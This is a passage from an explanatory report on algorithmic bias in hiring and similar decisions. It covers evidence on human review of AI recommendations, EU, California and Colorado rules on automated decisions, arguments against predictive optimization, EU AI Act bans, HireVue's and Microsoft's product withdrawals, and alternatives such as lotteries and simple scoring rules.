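Many of the recruiters also felt they had no real choice about using AI, because of pressure from managers, the need to work faster, and the large number of applications written with AI. Surati and colleagues found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing skills. If that continues, fewer reviewers will be able to judge an applicant without the software. The study cannot show how common these problems are, because it covers only people who already used generative AI, and only 19 of the 560 people the researchers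 contacted on LinkedIn took part.

### A Danish job portal where people did better

The best evidence in favour of review comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI has started each search by showing them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 of these searches made over 27 months. Kaya works for Jobindex.

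They measured fairness by gender with a ratio:

parity ratio = share of available women contacted ÷ share of available men contacted

A ratio of 1 means women and men were equally likely to hear from a recruiter, and a ratio below 1 means women were less likely. Kaya and Bogers call the measure conditional demographic parity because it can compare women and men with similar qualifications. The main analysis, however, counts everyone whose CV was online that month as "available". A low ratio could therefore partly reflect which jobs were vacant, for instance if many were for electricians, and does not by itself prove discrimination.

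| Who chose the candidates | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list | 0.854 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.791 |
| – candidates they then found themselves | 0.876 |

The row for AI alone is hypothetical. It shows what would have happened if Jobindex had contacted the AI's highest-ranked candidates automatically, in the same numbers as the recruiters did.

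The combination of recruiter and AI had the highest overall ratio, but recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in. The searches with and without AI were therefore for different kinds of job, and the ratio ranges from 0.37 for jobs in telecommunications to more than 3 for jobs in hairdressing.

Much of the apparent benefit of adding AI to human recruiters could come from the mix of jobs. The ratio among the AI's top candidates was 0.710 in searches where recruiters looked at its list and 0.699 across all searches, so it must have been about 0.68 where they skipped the list. This gap of about 0.03 existed before any recruiter had made a choice, and the combination's whole advantage over recruiters alone is 0.041. (The paper's text gives the advantage as 0.063, which does not match its own averages.)

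There is better evidence for the benefit of adding recruiters to the AI. Within the same 37,070 searches, the ratio was 0.710 for the AI's top candidates and 0.854 for the people recruiters contacted, so the mix of jobs cannot explain the difference. The more balanced lists did not seem to contain less suitable people, since candidates were about as likely to respond positively, but Jobindex does not know who was eventually hired.

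### Why reviewers helped in one study and not the other

Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender from its recruiters, while the American participants saw names that signalled race. Hiding names can stop reviewers from adding their own prejudices. It probably does not explain the whole difference, because the Americans chose both races equally when they saw the same kinds of names without AI, and began to favour one race when the AI did.

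Time is a more promising explanation. The Americans had less than a minute for each CV. Jobindex's recruiters set their own pace, although the company tells them to hurry in busy periods. The balance improved as they looked more closely at candidates. When they used the AI's list, the ratio was 0.734 among candidates who appeared on their screens, 0.783 among those whose details they opened, and 0.854 among those they contacted.

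The Danish recruiters at Jobindex could also search the whole database if they disliked the AI's suggestions, while the Americans had to pick three people from a fixed set of five. The candidates the Danish recruiters found by searching were the most balanced group in the study. An AI that screens people out before anyone sees them removes this option, because the reviewer never learns who is missing.

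Reviewers seem to need the authority to overrule the AI in order to catch its errors, but having that authority isn't enough. Jobindex's recruiters were responsible for the final list and skipped the AI's suggestions in 37% of searches. But the Americans were also free to ignore the AI, and mostly did not.

The studies also differ in whom they compared. One concerned race and equally good candidates, while the other concerned gender and candidates of varying quality. Neither varied names, time and searching separately, so we can only guess how much each mattered. Wilson and colleagues assigned the recommendations at random, so their study is stronger evidence that a biased AI changes people's choices, while Kaya and Bogers provide stronger evidence about professionals doing their normal work.

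### What counts as review in law

#### The European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

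European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a company can't get around the word "solely" just by having an employee approve every output. They say the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a company that scores job applicants might not be able to argue that the employer makes the decision if the employer nearly always follows the score. Whether Article 22 applies could then depend on evidence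 of how often reviewers disagree with the AI.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For hiring software, these duties start in December 2027. Awareness alone may not achieve much. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, even participants who thought the AI's recommendations were poor let them influence their choices.

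#### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. They cover significant decisions, including hiring, and require businesses to notify people and, with exceptions, to let them opt out. But they apply only where technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A business stays outside them if a person is involved who:

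- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

This test requires more than a signature on a form, but it checks only what the reviewer knows, does and may decide, not whether the reviewer catches any errors. A recruiter could read every CV, understand the score, have full authority and still reproduce the AI's bias, as the American participants did. Businesses also have a reason to appoint a reviewer even if the review achieves nothing, because doing so can free them from the duty to tell applicants about the AI.

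Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on the same day. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never came into force, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). The right to review arises after the decision. If a covered system makes a consequential decision that goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", according to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules clarifying what organisations must disclose.

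Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a law firm's guide, says that under the state's AI law, organisations must provide a human review only if it is commercially reasonable. An employer with 100,000 applicants may argue that it is not. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a rejected applicant who gets no review, or a careless one, cannot sue under it.

Review on request also covers only the people who ask for it. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 200 applicants, 10% of them request a review, and reviewers correct half of the errors they see. Reviews then correct 10 of the 200 errors. If the people who ask are mostly confident writers with good English, the reviews could widen the gap between groups.

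### Can a duty to review make things worse?

Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they have two basic flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. Second, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because they present human oversight as a safeguard when it does not work.

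Green also argues that human oversight lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. A vendor can say its software only advises and the customer decides. The agency can say a trained employee checked the case. The employee, who had a few minutes and a score from an expensive system, gets the blame. Whatever the merits of its case, Workday has made the vendor's argument in court, saying it made none of the decisions the plaintiffs challenge.

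Weak human review is better than none only if the organisation would have used the algorithm anyway. The promise of review may instead have persuaded officials to approve a system they would otherwise have refused, and it is difficult to tell which happened in a given case.

Green proposes instead that the institution bear the burden. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. Before the agency could adopt the system, the public would have to be able to review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval. This process would be slow, and it was designed for governments, so it would not cover private employers. But any employer could adopt the requirement for evidence.

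### Where reviewers have caught errors

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse and neglect use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule some of the recommendations.

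These workers had heard the caller's account and could look up a family's records. Jobindex's Danish recruiters could search a database. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had only applications that contained little information, and when they disagreed with a good AI they were usually wrong. Review has worked best where the reviewer had information beyond the AI's output, enough time to use it, and a practical way to choose differently. Even then it was incomplete, since the people Jobindex's recruiters contacted still included proportionally fewer women than men.

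An organisation can test whether its own reviewers meet this standard by slipping deliberately wrong scores into a trial run before they review real applicants. Counting how often reviewers overrule the AI is not enough, because reviewers who reverse 20% of the wrong scores and 20% of the right ones are not telling the two apart. The organisation should also compare the results by group, because reviewers who correct wrongful rejections more often for men than for women would add a bias of their own.

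## Which judgements about people should be kept from AI?

Repairing a model and having people review its judgements both leave some proxy bias. An organisation can also decline to use AI for a particular judgement, or give it a smaller part of the work. Legislators can ban a use.

### The argument against predicting what people will do

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes the broadest case for restriction. It defines "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. For example, a college might use machine learning to predict applicants' first-year grades and admit those with the highest predictions. The definition excludes a minimum test score, which uses no machine learning, and a model trained to imitate admissions officers, which doesn't predict a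 future outcome.

This definition of predictive optimization excludes the program at St George's, as well as any chatbot that rates CVs without predicting a particular outcome. Wang and colleagues don't claim that such systems are acceptable, but their argument is mainly about predictive optimization.

They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight with serious consequences. The eight were COMPAS for bail, the child protection score in Allegheny County, HireVue for hiring, Navigate for students at risk of dropping out, Upstart for loans, Facebook's suicide prediction, Velogica for life insurance, and Optum's ImpactPro, the health program that used cost in place of illness.

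Wang and colleagues raise seven objections, some of which depend on today's predictions being poor. To find out which ones do, suppose a model predicted its label correctly for every person it scored.

| Objection | Example | With perfect prediction of the label |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be about to leave because of poor marks or because of a move to another city, and tutoring helps only with the marks | Remains |
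| The label differs from the target | Arrests stand in for crimes | Remains |
| The training data do not match the people scored | Some places that use a bail tool have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in its training data | Disappears |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | One HireVue model would put the weaker of two candidates first in 32% of pairs | Disappears |
| Groups get unequal results | At one university, Navigate labelled Black women high risk 2.8 times as often as white women | Unequal error rates disappear, but unequal outcomes can remain |
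| People cannot contest the decision | Defendants cannot correct the criminal records that COMPAS uses | Errors disappear, but people may still object to the rule |
| People change their behaviour to suit the score | Job applicants fill their CVs with keywords from the advertisement | Can remain |

The last objection can apply even to accurate scores. A perfect model would not fall for keywords, but its scores could still create bad incentives. An American proposal would have allocated donor kidneys partly by how many years of life each patient stood to gain. However accurate the predictions, patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have given people with kidney disease less reason to look after themselves.

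More accurate models would therefore weaken the case against predictive optimization but not end it. The objection about labels disappears only if the label is the target itself. Answering the objection about decisions requires knowing what effect an intervention has. For example, a higher bail amount can make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

#### Why they think engineering is not enough

Developers can deal with some of these objections one at a time, but Wang and colleagues argue that each solution removes part of the system's appeal. A lender could run an experiment to learn whether its decisions help borrowers, but would have to wait years for the loans to end. A company could explain every decision and hear appeals, but this takes staff, and the software was supposed to save labour. Upstart uses more than 1,600 pieces of data about an applicant, so even a full explanation would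 be hard to challenge. Equalising a statistic between groups leaves the causes of the inequality in place.

They conclude that people should presume these systems illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise, and offer 27 questions for the developer to answer. They ask for more justification when the decision-maker is a government, when people can't go elsewhere, and when the decision imposes a burden such as jail. They have little objection to a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and advertises to them.

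The evidence is less complete than the conclusion suggests. Wang and colleagues consider seven objections to each of eight systems, and they rate their own evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 cases. They blame this mostly on companies' secrecy, which is a good reason to make developers answer the questions but does not show that a particular system has a particular fault. The paper also does not measure how well people make the same eight decisions.

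### The argument for the algorithm

Human decision-makers have many of the same faults. The economist Mullainathan describes a criminal justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and a single judge's decisions vary from day to day. Judges also release many high-risk people before trial while jailing low-risk ones. A fixed formula would at least treat identical files the same way.

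#### Bail in New York

The best-known evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which used records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Its model predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The model used the charge, criminal history and age, but not race.

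The selective labels problem arises here too, because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released. Courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges are more lenient than others, which let the researchers get around part of the problem.

In an invented example, two judges see similar groups of defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 and the strict judge releases 80. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and jails the ten it rates riskiest. That leaves 80 people, as many as the strict judge released. If fewer of them miss a court date than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge.

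The algorithm did choose better than the judges. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants it considered riskiest, and strict judges did not simply jail the next riskiest people. In a simulation covering all defendants, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. The researchers could also set it to reduce racial disparities in jailing while keeping most of these gains.

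The simulation had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. If judges had noticed something in court that the records left out, these estimates could be too favourable to the algorithm. The comparison between lenient and strict judges depends much less on the assumption that defendants with similar records would behave alike, so it is better evidence than the headline percentages that judges make avoidable mistakes.

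#### Hiring

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found similar evidence about recruiters in a 2018 study of 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test used an algorithm to rate applicants as green, yellow or red. New employees stayed about 15% longer after the companies introduced it, and managers who more often overruled the ratings ended up with employees who left sooner. Length of employment is easy to record, but it is only one part of doing a job well, and a manager may have had other reasons for overruling a rating.

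#### The critics' reply

In the bail simulation the algorithm decides, while in court a judge sees the score and then decides. Kentucky made risk scores a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson (2018) found that the change led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and new offences rose slightly instead of falling.

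Judges may also apply a score unevenly. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, some with a risk score and some without. The score lowered the chance of a prison or jail sentence from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants, but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. A score that would reduce inequality if judges followed it exactly could therefore increase inequality in practice.

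Another reply is that predicting missed court dates may be less useful than preventing them. Wang and colleagues point to research by Alissa Fishbane and colleagues, also in New York City, on people summoned to court for minor offences. A clearer summons form and text message reminders reduced missed court dates by 13–21%. This is not far below the 24.7% in the bail simulation, and it required no predictions about people. But the defendants in the bail study faced more serious charges, so reminders might work less well for them.

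The objection about labels is weaker against the bail study than against most systems in this debate, because courts record whether each released defendant turns up, which is what judges had to predict under the law. An employer who wants to predict commitment, or a city that wants to predict fraud, has no record that measures the outcome as closely.

#### Comparing a tool with what it replaces

An organisation that bans a tool usually goes back to the process the tool replaced, as Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers. The ban reduces discrimination only if the older process discriminates less than the tool. The organisation can check this by running both on the same cases and comparing their errors for each group.

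Comparisons between AI and human decisions should consider more than accuracy. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, argues that software usually replaces a formal procedure rather than one person's judgement. Hiring, lending and admissions usually follow such procedures, which exist partly because individuals are biased and inconsistent. They can require reasons, let people correct mistakes and allow appeals. A more accurate algorithm could still leave a rejected applicant worse off if it removed these protections. There may be less to lose in hiring, where many employers never explain a rejection.

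### What the European Union bans

Article 5 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act has banned several uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Four of the bans concern judgements about people.

| Banned use | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or on personality traits | Allowed if the system supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, and that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts |
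| Social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics | Banned only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour |
| Using biometric data, such as a face, to infer someone's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement |

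These bans cover only a small part of proxy bias. The ban on biometric categorisation leaves out sex, age and disability, and does not apply to a model that infers origin from a surname or a list of languages. The ban on crime prediction depends on the word "solely", so the developer of a reoffending score can argue that the ban does not apply because the score also uses verified facts, such as past convictions.

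The ban on inferring emotions is the most relevant to recruitment. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines apply it to systems that identify states such as anger, happiness or fear, or infer intentions. The guidelines include job applicants, but limit the ban to inferences from biometric data such as a face or voice. An employer in the EU therefore can't use software to infer enthusiasm from an applicant's face, but may use it to infer enthusiasm from a cover letter. The letter is no better as evidence of enthusiasm, and it may reveal the applicant's dialect.

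#### High-risk systems

The Act allows AI in recruitment, exam marking and decisions about welfare benefits, but classes most of these systems as high-risk, so they must have bias checks and human oversight.

The European Parliament voted to delay these duties on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved the delay on 29 June. The European Union published the amendments in its Official Journal on 24 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for these uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products. The Commission had wanted the date to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

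The delay doesn't affect the bans in Article 5, as the law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Until December 2027, an applicant in the EU who suspects that hiring software is biased has to rely mainly on equality and data protection law.

### Two companies that withdrew a product

#### HireVue's facial analysis

HireVue sells software that records applicants answering set interview questions and can score the recordings. The scores were once based partly on facial expressions. In 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission. According to EPIC (2021), HireVue had claimed that its tools could measure qualities such as "emotional intelligence" and "cognitive ability". The group called the tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

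HireVue stopped using facial analysis in new assessments in March 2020 and announced this in January 2021, according to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021). The company said its analysis of language had improved so much that visual analysis no longer added significant value.

According to HireVue's chief data scientist, nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and only 4% even for jobs with a lot of customer contact (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*). The company's chief executive said that this wasn't worth the concerns people had about bias.

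These are HireVue's own figures, and it is unclear how the company measured predictive power. If they are right, employers had been judging applicants' faces for almost no gain in accuracy. HireVue could have found this out before selling the feature, with the same simple test of removing an input and seeing how much worse the predictions get. It is harder to give up an input that improves predictions and also works as a proxy.

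The withdrawal left the rest of the scoring in place. Outside auditors hired by HireVue recommended that it look for bias in how the system scored different accents. They also found that minority applicants more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know", which the system had trouble scoring, so it sent more of their answers to human reviewers. Wang and colleagues do not count the audit as public, because anyone who downloads it has to agree not to share or quote the findings.

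#### Microsoft's emotion recognition

In June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering new customers software meant to recognise emotions from faces, and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* cites privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and a link between facial expressions and feelings that varies too much between situations, regions and groups of people. Privacy would matter however accurate the software was, but the other two reasons mean that it had no sound label to learn from.

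Microsoft also retired features that guessed a person's gender and age, because customers could use them to discriminate. It kept the technology for some accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. If the app describes a friend's expression wrongly, a blind user can ask the friend, but a rejected applicant has no similar way to check the AI's judgement.

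The Emotional AI research group's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that the withdrawal applied only to Microsoft's Azure Face services. For other systems that infer emotions, Microsoft promised only careful analysis. A company can also reverse a voluntary withdrawal, and its competitors don't have to follow.

### Giving AI a narrower task

An organisation can use AI for part of the work and leave it to a human to judge the person. This works best when a reviewer can check the AI's answers.

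**Extracting facts.** A model can find an applicant's nursing licence number and the dates of each job, and mark where each fact appears in the document. A recruiter can then check the answer in seconds, which is impossible with a rating for "motivation". The case for this use rests more on how easily the answers can be checked than on trials of real decisions. The model may still make more mistakes about some groups, for example by misreading foreign certificates, so the employer should measure errors by group here too.

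**Checking completeness.** Software can tell an applicant that a signature or payslip is missing. The danger is that the applicant is refused instead of being asked for it. After Indiana automated its welfare system in 2006, the state turned down more than a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the three years before. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks describes how a single missing document could count as a "failure to cooperate". Using software to ask for the document would have done much less harm.

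Fixed forms can also produce absurd results. In a home care assessment described in the textbook chapter, the assessor answered no when asked whether the person had any foot problems, because the person's foot had been amputated. A form needs a field for facts its designers did not expect, and someone needs to read what is entered there.

**Scoring a work sample.** An employer can ask applicants to do a piece of the job and have AI mark it against a list of criteria. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed decades of research on hiring methods and estimated a correlation of 0.33 between work samples and later job performance. That is an R² of about 0.11, which means that using work samples cuts the typical error in predicting performance by about 6%. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers follow set scoring rules, did somewhat better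 at 0.42 (an R² of 0.18, or a cut of 9%). These are among the best methods available, but each leaves most of the differences in employees' performance unexplained.

Most of these figures come from scores given by people, not AI. Language models have marked work down for its writing style even when told not to, so a rubric alone does not remove the bias. AI is safer for criteria with a definite answer, such as whether a program passes its tests or an invoice adds up, than for criteria such as "communicates clearly".

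**Conducting the interview.** AI can also collect the evidence and leave people to judge it. In a 2025 experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, human recruiters or an AI voice agent interviewed about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. With AI interviews, 12% more applicants got an offer and 17% more were still in the job after a month. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most narrow uses, but it covers only one kind of work, and speech recognition may work less well for some accents.

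The EU's AI Act encourages this division of labour. A recruitment system can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, poses no significant risk and does not profile people. The provider decides whether its system qualifies. The Commission proposed ending the requirement to register exempt systems, but the law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the proposal failed, so regulators and the public will be able to see which providers have used the exemption.

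### Lotteries and published rules

Some decisions don't need a prediction about each person. Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries for scarce places, with a random draw among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They think lotteries are unsuitable for decisions such as bail, where people in the same position should get the same treatment.

How much a college loses by using a lottery depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and their true ability averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The college can take the 100 applicants with the highest test scores or pick 100 at random from the top 400.

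| Reliability of the test | Average ability of the top 100 | Average ability of 100 drawn from the top 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66.6 | 59.2 |
| 0.3 | 59.6 | 55.3 |
| 0.03 | 53.0 | 51.7 |

Using the lottery instead of an excellent test loses more than seven points of ability. If the test's reliability is only 0.03, which matches the median R² in the study of 484 life outcomes, the loss is little more than one point.

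A lottery also reduces the effect of a small penalty. In a strict ranking, an applicant who loses two points for a hobby can drop from 95th to 120th and miss out on a place. In the draw, they would have the same one-in-four chance at either rank. But a biased test can still put people below the minimum standard, which keeps them out of the draw.

Medical schools in the Netherlands used lotteries for decades, usually giving better odds to applicants with higher school grades. Lianne Mulder and colleagues (2022) found that replacing the lottery with selection made opportunities less equal and students less diverse. But they did not think a lottery was the solution, because inequality begins before people apply.

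#### Simple rules

A published rule sorts people by a few facts that anyone can check. Wang and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. When vaccines were scarce, officials gave priority to groups such as health workers and older people, rather than using a model to rank everyone by their risk of death. People could understand the order, argue about it and estimate when their turn would come, and officials could reward health workers for the risks they had taken. These arguments concern fairness and practicality, and Wang and colleagues do not measure whether a model would have saved more lives. They also accept that such categories can be crude, and that well-organised groups can lobby for a better place in the queue.

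The evidence on accuracy is better. *Psychological AI* describes a method for building a rule that predicts whether a defendant will appear in court. A researcher selects a few informative features, uses regression to find their weights, and rounds the weights to small whole numbers. The rule might give two points for each missed court date and one point for being under 25 (these numbers are invented). Jongbin Jung and colleagues tested such rules on 22 kinds of decision and found them about as accurate as complex models that used far more information. The rules also did much better than judges on bail decisions. Much of the advantage that Kleinberg and colleagues found may therefore be available without a complex model.

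A simple rule can still discriminate. The rule for court appearances uses age openly, and an employer's rule requiring five years of continuous work would exclude many people who took time off to care for children. But an applicant can see what such a rule requires and challenge it without obtaining a model or its training data.
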